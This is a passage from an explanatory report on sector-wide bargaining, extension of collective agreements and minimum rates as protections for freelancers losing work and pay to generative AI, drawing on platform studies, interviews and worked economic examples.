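# Sector-wide bargaining as protection for freelancers displaced by generative AI

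## What is sector-wide bargaining, and how does freelance work differ from employment?

In sector-wide bargaining, organisations of workers negotiate with organisations of employers or clients to set pay and conditions for a whole industry or occupation. It is common in Europe and rare in the United States. In many countries the government can make the agreement binding on firms and workers that took no part in it. This system developed for employees, who work for a wage under an employer's direction.

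Sector-wide agreements mostly do not cover freelancers. Freelancers sell their own labour to clients but are neither employees of those clients nor employers themselves; European law uses the term "solo self-employed". Many translators, illustrators, copywriters and programmers work this way. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, can now do part of the work that clients used to pay them for. Clients may respond by offering less for the same job or by not hiring a freelancer at all. It is unclear whether sector-wide bargaining, which was designed to set employees' pay, can protect people whose clients may stop buying their labour.

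### Levels of bargaining

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, defines collective bargaining as negotiation between workers' organisations and one or more employers, or employers' organisations, over working conditions and relations between the two sides. It normally produces a written collective agreement that binds both sides for a stated period. Countries differ a good deal in how many employers take part.

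In firm-level bargaining, a union negotiates with one company. This is the usual arrangement in the United States, where the default bargaining unit under the main federal law on private-sector unions is a single worksite of a single employer. A company that agrees to higher pay must compete with rivals that have made no such agreement, so it has a reason to resist.

Multi-employer bargaining reduces that problem by bringing several companies into one negotiation. *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a May 2026 settlement between a hotel workers' union and the Hotel Association of New York that covers nearly 30,000 workers and 250 hotels. Such an agreement binds only the employers that chose to join. American unions can propose this kind of bargaining but cannot insist on it.

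Unions and employers' organisations negotiate a sectoral agreement for a whole industry, such as metalworking or chemicals. The Economic Policy Institute uses the term only for agreements that cover every employer in the industry. In much of Europe, people also use it for agreements that initially bind only the employers' organisation's member firms. Individual firms and their unions can often add better terms.

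### Extension

In *Collective Agreements*, a comparative volume from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, Hayter and Visser (2018) start from the rule that a collective agreement legally binds only the organisations that signed it and their members. In practice, its coverage extends beyond them in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A collective agreement can reach beyond the parties that signed it in two ways. First, an employer bound by an agreement usually gives the same terms to staff who do not belong to the union, and in some countries, including the Netherlands and Spain, the law requires it to. Lawyers call this effect *erga omnes*, "towards everybody". Second, through extension, a government can make the agreement binding on firms in the sector that neither signed it nor belong to an organisation that did. Eurofound, the European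 Union's agency for research on working conditions, uses "extension" for both. The narrower sense is more useful for freelancers, because the hard part is binding clients who never agreed to negotiate.

The ILO set out principles for extending collective agreements in a 1951 recommendation. Before extending an agreement, a government may require that it already cover a "sufficiently representative" number of the employers and workers concerned, that a signing organisation request the extension, and that the employers and workers it would newly cover have a chance to comment. Hayter and Visser explain that officials usually measure representativeness by the number of people employed by the employers' association's member firms. If a publisher buys forty book covers a year from eleven freelance illustrators, this count includes none of them, because the publisher doesn't employ them.

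Extension is meant to stop firms from competing by paying less. Governments adopted it widely during the Depression of the 1930s, when organised employers feared that cheaper rivals would undercut them. Britain passed a special act for its cotton industry in 1934, after an official inquiry warned that collective bargaining there might collapse. Critics argue that large firms can use extension to impose their own costs on small competitors, and that fixed wage floors destroy jobs in a downturn.

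Extension also differs from a statutory minimum wage. A legislature normally sets one hourly floor for the whole economy. An extended agreement is first negotiated by people who know the trade, who can set a pay scale for each occupation and renegotiate it when technology changes. *Making collective bargaining more inclusive* (Hayter and Visser, 2021) credits extension with some advantages of both a contract and a statute. The difference is particularly important for freelancers, because an hourly floor is hard to apply to a translator who charges by the word, whereas negotiators for the trade could agree a price per word.

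### How a small union can cover a whole sector

Union density is the share of workers who belong to a union. Bargaining coverage is the share who work under terms set by a collective agreement, whether or not they belong to a union, and it can differ greatly from density.

Suppose a sector has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 (10%) are union members. The employers that sign the agreement, directly or through their association, employ 600 people. They apply it to all their staff, not only union members, so it covers 600 people (60%) instead of at most 100. The labour minister then extends it to the firms that employ the remaining 400, which raises coverage to 100% while union density stays at 10%.

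In general, if *s* is the share of employees who work for signing employers, and *e* is the share of the remaining employees whom the extension reaches, then

coverage = *s* + *e*(1 − *s*).

With *s* = 0.6 and *e* = 1, coverage is 100%. If the minister exempts small firms that employ a quarter of the remaining 400 people, *e* falls to 0.75 and coverage to 90%. The formula includes the organisation of employers but not density. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* identifies employers' strength and willingness to negotiate as a key influence on coverage.

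Few French workers join a union, but the OECD's *Enhancing Sectoral Collective Bargaining in Chile* (2025) puts collective agreement coverage in France at almost 100%. It attributes this to extension, which applies agreements to employers that did not sign them. Across OECD countries, an average of 15% of workers belong to a union and about a third are covered by a collective agreement. IZA World of Labor's *Employment and wage effects of extending collective bargaining agreements* describes the same gap between membership and coverage in other countries that extend agreements.

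Bargaining can be weak even where coverage is high. A union that represents a tenth of the workforce may have to accept poor terms, and the OECD warns that high coverage figures may include expired agreements whose terms remain formally valid.

Both statistics also exclude freelancers because they count only employees. The OECD removes self-employed members from union figures before it calculates density. Suppose 250 freelancers also work in the sector above and the agreement does not apply to them. Official coverage stays at 100%, although the agreement protects only 1,000 of the 1,250 people, or 80%. Coverage also does not measure lost work. If firms replaced 300 of the 1,000 employees with software, coverage of the remaining 700 would still be 100%.

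### Standards boards

Some governments set terms for a sector without waiting for a collective agreement. A standards board, also called a wage board, is a public body that sets or recommends minimum terms for an industry. Its members usually represent workers, employers and the government. Officials normally appoint them, so a board can start work where the union is weak or no employers' association exists, but this also makes it dependent on politics. In 2023, California created a nine-member fast food council with power to raise the industry's minimum wage and develop other standards. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the council stopped meeting when its chair resigned in June 2025, and by the middle of 2026 the governor had not named a successor.

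Sector boards vary widely in their powers. Minnesota's board for nursing homes can make binding rules on pay, and in 2024 it adopted a minimum of $19 an hour for 2026, subject to federal approval. Seattle's board for domestic workers, founded in 2018, can only advise the city. Its makeup is still relevant to freelance markets because it includes employers who have no association to represent them. Cleaners and nannies often work for private households, so the city reserved seats for people who hire domestic workers.

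### Five working arrangements

Whether any of these institutions can help a particular worker depends on who decides the price, what the client pays for, and whether there is anyone to negotiate with. The table gives the usual pattern, but individual cases often differ, and many people move between arrangements within a month.

| Arrangement | Who usually sets the price | What the buyer pays for | Who could sit opposite the worker |
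|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer, within any collective agreement | Hours or months, sometimes pieces | The employer or its association |
| Contractor dependent on one client | Mostly the client | Days, months or a project | The client or its association |
| Commissioned worker with many clients | Client and worker, job by job; large clients often have fixed fees | A piece (a word, an image, an article) or a project | Associations of publishers, agencies or other regular clients, where they exist |
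| Platform worker in person | Usually the platform | A trip, delivery or visit | The platform companies |
| Platform worker online | The client, the worker's bid or the platform | An hour, a project or a small task | The platform, its larger clients, or both |

An employer pays employees for their time and bears the risk of having too little work for them. If software takes over half of an employee's tasks, the wage continues until the employer changes or ends the contract, which in many countries requires notice. Freelancers bear this risk themselves, because a client can stop ordering work without having to dismiss anyone.

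Contractors who depend on one client are economically close to employees. To identify them, researchers commonly look at whether a person has more than one client, has the authority to hire staff, and makes the important business decisions. Some of these contractors are effectively employees whom a company has labelled self-employed to avoid taxes and labour law. Bargaining is easier for this group than for other freelancers because the client is the obvious counterpart and may already belong to an employers' association.

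Commissioned workers with many clients are much harder to assign to a sector. In the same month, a translator may work for a publisher, a law firm, a machine manufacturer and a tourist office. These clients belong to four industries, and translation is a minor expense in each. An agreement for the publishing industry would cover only one of the four jobs. Governments can also extend an agreement to a whole occupation, and one for all translators would cover all four jobs, but then somebody has to negotiate for everyone who buys translations. Translation agencies are the most likely candidates, but they do not represent clients who hire translators directly.

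Platform workers get their jobs through a digital labour platform, a company that uses software to match or assign work. For in-person work such as driving, it is easy to identify whom to bargain with, because a few companies typically set the fares and keep a record of every driver. Massachusetts built on this with a 2024 law that lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively without first becoming employees. The companies must give the state their lists of drivers. An organisation that collects signed cards from 5% of the drivers gets access to the list, and with 25% it can become the representative of all of them, an estimated 70,000 people. The companies must then negotiate, and once the state approves an agreement, it applies to every driver and every ride-hailing company in Massachusetts. The Economic Policy Institute reports that a union became the drivers' representative in May 2026.

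Online platform work has some of the same features, since the platform can identify the workers and clients. But many online platforms let the two parties set the price, and a designer in Manila may bid for a job from a client in Toronto on a website run from California. A state legislature has far less power to regulate that transaction than a taxi ride in Boston. The European Union's directive on platform work addresses part of this problem by covering work performed in the Union, wherever the platform is based. Its rules on management by algorithm also protect people without an employment contract.

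The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), the most recent international standard, covers people who work through platforms online or in person, whatever their employment status. It binds only countries that ratify it (Eurofound, 2026), which must promote the right to collective bargaining across the platform economy. It guarantees the applicable minimum wage only to platform workers in an employment relationship, but includes a provision for governments to consider extending that guarantee to the rest. Because the convention is limited to platform work, it does not cover an illustrator who finds clients by e-mail, even if she draws the same picture for the same client as a colleague who works through a platform.

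For all of these workers, displacement is the loss of work or income because a client uses AI, and it can come through lower fees or fewer orders. Suppose an illustrator sells ten drawings a month at €300 each and earns €3,000. If clients point to an image generator and push the fee down to €200, monthly income falls to €2,000. If they keep paying €300 but order only five drawings, it falls to €1,500. A binding minimum rate of €300 would fully reverse the first loss, as long as clients kept ordering ten drawings. It would not restore the five lost orders in the second case, and if the higher fee pushed more clients towards the software, orders would fall further.

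## What has generative AI done to freelance work and pay?

Clients on online platforms now order less writing, translation and simple design from freelancers, and researchers have traced part of this fall to generative AI. The effect on pay is harder to establish because most datasets count job posts, and few record what the same job paid before and after AI.

Besides placing fewer orders and paying lower fees, clients may generate a draft with AI and hire a freelancer to correct it, often for less than the original work would have cost. The same freelancer can face all three harms in one month.

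### Commissions that disappear

The first evidence came from the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared the number of postings on a large freelance platform for writing and coding jobs that software could easily automate with the number for jobs that relied more on manual skill. Hasan (2026) reports in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* that they found postings for the automatable jobs fell by 21% relative to the others within eight months, and postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

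Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose postings for writing fall from 1,000 to 750, while postings for the comparison jobs fall from 1,000 to 950. Writing postings have fallen by 21% relative to the comparison jobs. A general slump in freelance hiring would reduce both numbers and mostly cancel out. The method works only if postings for both kinds of work would have moved in parallel without AI.

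Hui, Reshef and Zhou tracked 92,547 freelancers, rather than job postings, on Upwork, a large online marketplace where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. Artists also lost jobs and earnings after image generators appeared. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that even high-quality freelancers suffered.

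The same review describes a study in which Teutloff and co-authors sorted job postings by skill. Demand fell for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, and fell most for short jobs. For skills that complement AI, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for experienced freelancers but dropped for beginners.

All three studies are about early tools. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) extends the record to March 2026. It follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers who each won at least one contract in 2022 and together completed 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 onwards. Each freelancer's AI exposure score is the share of tasks in their occupation that a language model could help a person finish in at most half the time, at equal quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

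After ChatGPT's release, contracts per freelancer in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% relative to categories with no exposure. The gap was still widening more than three years later, reaching 9.6% in the last year of the data. The true loss may be larger, because Siddiq and Zhang could not observe people who had closed their accounts. Their 7% figure is compatible with the earlier 21%, which measured postings rather than established freelancers' contracts.

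Simple counts of job postings show steeper falls. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports an analysis by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. These counts have no comparison group, so they mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Jobs of that size include a poster, a few product descriptions or the translation of an ordinary document.

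*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) examines whether clients post fewer jobs for the things people do with ChatGPT. Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both companies benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers complement each other. The companies also have data that outsiders cannot get.

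The team sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork postings in the first half of 2026. Over two years from early 2023, content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. Of the 63 categories the team compared, 43 fitted a simple pattern of substitution: categories for which people used ChatGPT relatively often lost share on Upwork, and those for which people used it less gained share. Web development was one of the 20 exceptions. It lost almost two percentage points of share in the year to the first half of 2026, although it made up less than 0.5% of the ChatGPT conversations. Some clients may build websites with other AI tools, which this comparison leaves out.

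A category's share of postings can also rise while its number of postings falls. Huxiu reports that total Upwork postings fell 19.1% in the first half of 2026. With a drop of that size, a category whose share grew from 10% to 11% would still lose about 11% of its postings.

The Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the most direct measure of how much of a freelancer's work a client could now hand over entirely to AI. It contains 240 projects that Upwork freelancers had completed, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026). An AI system gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

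In October 2025, the best AI system produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Two other new models scored 8.3% and 6.3%. Part of the improvement came from a better set-up, in which a separate AI critic reviewed each draft and sent it back for revision. Because the best score rose sixfold in about nine months, the July figure is better read as a lower bound on current performance than as an estimate of it.

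The index probably also understates the threat to commissions. A client may accept work that is worse than a professional's if it costs much less. The 240 projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the evaluators capped spending on Claude Fable 5 at $150 per project. Clients may also order less work from freelancers even when AI can't finish the product. One web developer whom Hasan interviewed said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI before they get stuck. That project would count as a failure for AI on the index, even though the freelancer has lost more than half of the job.

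### Lower pay for the work that remains

Pay may have fallen, judging by the figures from Hui, Reshef and Zhou. If writers get 2% fewer jobs and earn 5.2% less, they earn about 3% less per job. This could be because fees have fallen or because writers are doing smaller jobs.

Siddiq and Zhang tested whether clients now give less weight to skill and more to price when choosing freelancers. They divided each Upwork profile into four parts: the freelancer's self-description, credentials such as education and past employment, reputation on the platform, and posted hourly rate. They used a language model to convert the text into numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings got similar values. They then built a statistical model for each quarter to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win.

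To see how much each group of information mattered, they fitted the model with every possible combination of the four, 16 in all. They then averaged how much the prediction changed when they added a given group. This average is called a Shapley value. For group *k*, it is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (3 − |S|)! / 4! ] × [ ŷ(S ∪ {k}) − ŷ(S) ],

where *S* runs through every combination of the other three groups, |*S*| is the number of groups in it, and ŷ(*S*) is the prediction from those groups alone.

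Suppose there are only two groups, skill and price, and the model predicts 2 contracts with no information about a freelancer, 3 with skill alone, 2.5 with price alone and 3.4 with both. Skill adds 1 contract if it enters first and 0.9 if it enters second, so its contribution is the average, 0.95. Price adds 0.5 or 0.4, so its contribution is 0.45. The two contributions add up to the full difference of 1.4 contracts. Siddiq and Zhang applied the same method to the logarithm of contracts, then compared how the contributions changed in more and less exposed occupations.

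The table shows the change in the most exposed categories relative to categories with no exposure.

| Measure | All quarters after ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three skill groups to predicted contracts | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price to predicted contracts | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead in contracts of freelancers with strong skill signals over those with weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
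| Lead in contracts of higher-priced freelancers over lower-priced ones | −3.2% (not statistically significant) | −7.9% |

Skill's contribution fell partly because the four contributions add up to predicted demand, so at least one had to fall when demand fell in the exposed categories. Price's contribution rose despite this. The rise could mean that clients want cheaper workers, or that they have started to treat a high rate as a sign of quality. The last row makes the first explanation more likely, because work moved towards freelancers with lower rates. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients increasingly see freelancers as interchangeable, a change they call commoditisation.

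Their data do not show that anyone's fee fell. The data include posted hourly rates from only a single date in March 2026, and 61% of the contracts had a fixed price. If a client switches from an expensive translator to a cheaper one, the average price of a translation falls even if neither translator changes their rate. The expensive translator loses a commission, and the cheaper one may benefit.

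Interviews show more clearly how an individual price falls. Hasan, a former platform freelancer, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. One of them, a designer who had moved to academic writing, said freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. The rule collapsed, and designers now charge one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template services such as Canva. The freelancers had no way to hold newcomers to the rule.

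Clients also cite AI when negotiating pay. A freelancer who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing told Hasan that clients offered her less for a project and, when she asked why, replied, "I can do this with AI, too." The claim helped push down the offer, even though the clients may not have been able to do the job well with AI.

Twenty-one of the 30 participants used generative AI in their own work, and 13 of these said that it was replacing freelancers. Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind", in which each person adopts AI to keep up, but the work looks easier and its price falls when competitors and clients have the same tools. This plausibly explains how faster work could leave freelancers no richer, but only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most participants were young students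 whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

### Work that turns into correction

As machine translation improved, well before ChatGPT, agencies increasingly asked translators to correct a machine's draft, a job known as post-editing, and paid less for it than for a new translation. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that the same change is now reaching writers and programmers. In interviews for a study still in progress, freelancers told him that clients generate a first version themselves, notice that it sounds like a machine, and hire someone to fix it for less than they used to pay for original work.

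A lower price per word does not by itself mean lower hourly pay. Suppose a translator charges €0.10 a word and translates 500 words an hour, earning €50. If post-editing pays €0.05 a word, the translator has to correct 1,000 words an hour to earn as much. At 700 words an hour, pay falls to €35. Hourly pay therefore depends on the quality of the machine translation, and Rajpal points out that correcting fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch.

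Clients may pay too little for correcting AI output because they underestimate how hard it is. Rajpal cites experiments by Kim and co-authors in which people paid workers less for using AI, even when the quality of the result was the same. Correction work may also erode freelancers' skills. They learn mainly through paid jobs, so a writer who spends the week removing a chatbot's mistakes gets less practice at writing. If AI later makes fewer mistakes, the correction work may disappear too, and the writer will be less able to compete for the jobs that remain. Rajpal predicts this but has no measurements of skill or pay over time.

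Demand for cleaning up AI output seems to be growing. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a Guardian report that listings for this work rose by 87%, while freelancers complained of low offers. A large percentage increase can still be a small number of jobs, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the lost writing work these jobs replace.

Some correction work is skilled. The developer who described half-built software projects told Hasan that finishing them takes a fairly senior programmer. Someone with scarce skills may be able to charge well for this, whereas a copywriter who tidies up blog posts competes with far more people. There is no good data on how either one's hourly earnings compare with what they earned before.

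### Who gains and who loses

Clients who can now do a small job themselves gain most directly, since they save the fee. Some freelancers also benefit from new AI-related work, mostly through larger projects rather than higher hourly rates. Chin and colleagues compared postings for work involving AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output with other postings in the same category and month. Fixed-price budgets were 52% higher for the AI-related jobs. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days of AI-related hourly contracts.

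This makes Upwork's marketing look too optimistic. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* advertises an hourly premium of more than 40% for freelancers who do AI-related work. The two figures measure slightly different things, since one covers what freelancers receive and the other what clients post. But much of the 40% probably reflects the kind of work involved, because machine-learning engineers charged more than copywriters long before ChatGPT.

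More AI-related work does not always mean higher pay. Huxiu reports that the number of generative AI and creative production contracts on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. Among conventional jobs, video and animation's share of Upwork postings rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to the first half of 2026, and mobile development's rose by 2.3 points. Content writing's already small share fell by almost a third. Data entry and transcription, data extraction, and data analysis each lost about 0.3 points.

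Beginners have lost many of the jobs they used to start with. According to Huxiu, entry-level jobs fell from almost 15% of Upwork's postings in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025, and their number fell by a further 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Nearly half of the new AI-related IT projects require expert experience. Of the 16 people in Hasan's sample who thought AI was replacing freelancers, 11 expected others to lose work, such as beginners, people who do basic tasks or workers in another trade.

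Experience does not reliably protect freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang found that the advantage of a strong profile shrank most in occupations exposed to AI, and Hui, Reshef and Zhou found larger losses among top writers. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of work by Teutloff and co-authors helps to reconcile these results: demand moves away from experts where AI can replace a skill, but may move towards them where AI complements it. An expert copywriter and a novice programmer can therefore both lose work while an expert programmer gains it.

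Some freelancers adapt by changing trade. Chin and colleagues describe research by Yiu and co-authors, who found that exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts. Specialised knowledge limited how far they could move. A legal translator with 20 years of experience cannot easily become a video editor, and would have to compete with existing video editors for work.

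### What the data cannot attribute to AI

Difference-in-differences compares changes in AI-exposed work with changes in other work, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low if AI also affects the other work. If displaced writers start to bid for marketing jobs, contracts per freelancer also fall in the comparison group, and the estimate understates the damage. If clients use what they save on writing to pay for a new website, work in the comparison group grows, and the estimate overstates the loss in writing.

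The number of freelancers also appears to have grown. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled knowledge workers in the United States and reported that the share who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year. More freelancers competing for fewer jobs would push down fees even if AI had no direct effect on what clients will pay. AI may have contributed to this increase by making it easier to enter a trade or harder to find a permanent job, but the survey figures are not enough to separate these causes from others.

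A drop in fees can also overstate the drop in hourly income. Online freelancers spend much of their time on unpaid tasks, which AI can speed up. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, modelled this for writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development, and found that the time saved offsets part of the loss on paid work. In Latif's survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi, workers reported both new ways of doing their tasks and stronger competition. The saved hours are useful only if freelancers can fill them with other paid work.

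Almost all of these measurements come from online platforms, and most come from Upwork alone. They leave out freelancers such as an illustrator who works for the same three publishers every year. She may stay protected for longer than freelancers on the platforms because of these long relationships, or her publishers may buy fewer pictures without posting a job that researchers could count. To separate lower fees from lost commissions, researchers would need to track what clients pay for the same kind of task over time, as Hasan proposes, and do so outside the platforms too.

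## Can a minimum rate help when the client can use AI instead?

A minimum rate raises freelancers' income if clients have been paying less than they are willing to pay. If the minimum exceeds what clients are willing to pay, they stop hiring. Generative AI lowers the most that many clients will pay, so freelancers start losing work at a lower minimum rate.

### A competitive market

In a competitive market without AI, no client can push the price down, because translators would work for somebody else. The price settles where clients want as many translations as translators are willing to do. Suppose this happens at €80, with 100 translations a week. With a minimum of €100, clients who value a translation at only €90 stop ordering, and the weekly number falls to, say, 85. Translators as a group earn €8,500 instead of €8,000, but some have lost work.

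Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, divide such losses into two parts. Through the substitution effect, firms replace the more expensive workers with machines or more skilled staff. Through the scale effect, higher costs raise the price of the product, so customers buy less of it and the firm needs less labour. A publisher might use software to translate some foreign novels and drop others from its list. In this model, a minimum above the going price always reduces employment among the workers it covers.

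### Buyer power

The result changes if clients can pay less than the work is worth to them without losing all their workers. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure this power by the elasticity of labour supply to a single firm,

η = ∂ log *L* / ∂ log *w*,

where *L* is the number of people who work for the firm and *w* is what it pays them. If η is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workers. Under perfect competition it would lose all of them, so η is infinite. A firm can have this power even when it has many competitors, because workers may know of only a few other jobs or may like this one for reasons besides pay.

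If nothing else constrains the firm, it makes the most profit by paying

*w* = η / (1 + η) × MRPL,

where MRPL, the marginal revenue product of labour, is the revenue that one more worker brings in. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. At the median, the formula gives a wage of two-thirds of what the worker brings in. Caldwell and colleagues caution that firms do not always use this power to the full, since fairness norms, minimum wages and sectoral pay floors can all hold them back.

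A minimum can raise both pay and employment in such a market. Suppose a translation agency earns €100 from each document, and each translator does one document a week. At €40 per document the agency finds four translators, at €50 five, at €60 six, and so on. It must pay every translator the same rate. Five translators cost €250 and six cost €360, so the sixth adds €110 to costs and only €100 to revenue. The agency therefore hires five and pays each €50.

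With a minimum of €70, the agency can no longer save money by keeping its team small. Seven translators will work at that rate, and each costs €70 and brings in €100, so the agency hires all seven. The minimum could rise to €100 without reducing employment in this example, although the agency would then make no profit. At €101, the agency would lose money on each translator, so it would hire nobody.

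Clients' buyer power over online freelancers seems to depend on the platform. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small tasks at a take-it-or-leave-it price. η was only about 0.1, both in data from the site and in five experiments that randomly varied payments, so a client who cut pay by 10% would lose about 1% of its workers.

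Stanton and Thomas, in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied a platform where freelancers bid for hourly work. They used 170,000 job openings from 2008 to 2010 to estimate what each hour was worth to the client and what it cost the freelancer, including the value of the freelancer's time. Hired freelancers charged 28% more than their costs on average and received 46% of the combined gain to client and freelancer. They could charge above their costs because clients saw them as different from one another and typically considered only about 18 applicants. A minimum rate would therefore have had much less underpayment to correct on this platform than on Mechanical Turk. An illustrator who depends on three publishers with fixed fees is probably closer to the position of the Mechanical Turk workers.

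### AI as a ceiling on the price

Suppose a human translation is worth €300 to a client. An AI translation is worth €260 because it is less accurate, and costs €60 to produce and check. Using AI leaves the client €200 better off. Hiring a translator at price *p* leaves the client 300 − *p* better off, so the client hires a person only if *p* is €100 or less. In general,

ceiling = *V*ₕ − (*V*ₐ − *c*),

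where *V*ₕ is the value of the human translation, *V*ₐ is the value of the AI translation and *c* is the cost of producing and checking it. The ceiling is the difference in quality (€40) plus the cost of the AI route (€60). If AI cannot do the job usefully at all, the ceiling is the full €300.

Now suppose buyer power holds the price at €70. A minimum of €90 raises the translator's pay by €20, and the client still prefers her to the software. With a minimum of €110, she loses the job. The table shows how these results change as AI improves.

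| AI available to the client | Ceiling | No minimum, price of €70 | Minimum of €90 | Minimum of €110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that is usable | €300 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Worth €260, costs €60 | €100 | Hired | Hired | Not hired |
| Worth €290, costs €60 | €70 | Hired | Not hired | Not hired |
| Worth €260, costs €10 | €50 | Not hired | Not hired | Not hired |

In the last row, even without a minimum, the translator loses the job if she charges her old price. She could keep it by accepting €50, but a minimum of €70 would forbid that. If she would not do the work for less than €60, the minimum makes no difference, because no price suits both sides.

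AI can also reduce her pay even if she keeps the job. The formula for buyer power bases the client's offer on how much the client gains by hiring her instead of using the next best option. That gain was €300 before AI and is now €100. With an η of about 2.3, the client would have offered her €210 before and would offer €70 now. If the AI cost then fell to €10, the offer would fall to €35. A minimum rate can prevent part of this decline if it stays below the ceiling.

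Only the client knows where the ceiling is. When clients told a freelancer in Hasan's interviews that they could do her work with AI, she had no way to check whether they were bluffing. Negotiators who set a rate for a whole sector have the same problem, and the ceiling varies widely between jobs. If an accurate translation of a contract is worth €1,000, an AI version is worth only €400 because a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, and using AI again costs €60, the ceiling is €660. A minimum of €110 would do no harm there, but it would end the commission in the first example.

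### Many clients with different ceilings

A sector-wide minimum applies to many clients at once, so some will pay it and others will use AI instead. Suppose ten clients each need one translation, and the most they would pay a translator is €200, €160, €130, €120, €110, €100, €95, €90, €75 and €70. If AI becomes €20 cheaper for every client, each of these ceilings falls by €20. Translators' total earnings are the price times the number of commissions.

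| Price | Commissions before AI gets cheaper | Total earnings | Commissions after | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €70 | 10 | €700 | 8 | €560 |
| €90 | 8 | €720 | 5 | €450 |
| €110 | 5 | €550 | 3 | €330 |

Before AI gets cheaper, raising the price from €70 to €90 increases total earnings slightly, because the 29% higher price outweighs a 20% fall in commissions. After AI gets cheaper, the same minimum reduces earnings from €560 to €450. A rate that was sensible when negotiators chose it could therefore be harmful a year later.

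If a higher minimum raises the price of a commission by a fraction *g*, total earnings rise only if the number of commissions falls by less than *g*/(1 + *g*). For small increases, this limit is approximately *g* itself. A 29% increase can make up for a loss of at most about 22% of commissions.

Stanton and Thomas's estimates suggest that when freelancers' rates rise, online clients cut hiring by a much larger percentage. When all the bids for a job rose by 1%, the chance that the client would hire anyone fell by about 3.2% for the most common type of client and 4.5% for the most price-sensitive type. These figures predate generative AI, which has given clients another alternative. But they may overstate the response to a sector-wide rate, because clients could leave the platform studied and hire more cheaply elsewhere, which is harder if the minimum applies everywhere.

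In their paper's supplemental appendix, Stanton and Thomas simulated a $7 hourly minimum on the same platform. For clients who had never hired there, bids rose by 34% and the hiring rate fell by 30%. For those who had, bids rose by 47% and the hiring rate fell by 34%. The freelancers' total gain, meaning their pay minus their costs, fell by 2.6%. It fell much further when the simulation allowed clients who had received high bids to post fewer jobs later. Freelancers gained slightly overall only if better-qualified people replaced those whom the minimum had priced out and high bids did not discourage future posts. Even then, some freelancers lost, and the gains went partly to other people. The economist John Horton tested real minimum rates in an experiment on a platform and also found that clients later posted fewer jobs.

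Total earnings from translation don't account for what translators could earn from other work in the same time. Suppose they could earn €60 in the time each translation takes. At a price of €70, ten commissions bring translators €100 more than the other work would. At €110, five commissions bring €250 more, even though total earnings from translation are €150 lower. A fairly high minimum can therefore be worthwhile if people who lose commissions have other paid work to turn to. If AI is also reducing demand for that other work, the freed time is worth much less.

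### Undercutting among freelancers

A minimum rate may also help if the price is low because freelancers undercut one another. In Stanton and Thomas's data, about 16,600 people a month applied for 5,600 hourly jobs, and clients hired only 1,100 of those applicants. With so many unsuccessful applicants, someone is usually willing to charge less.

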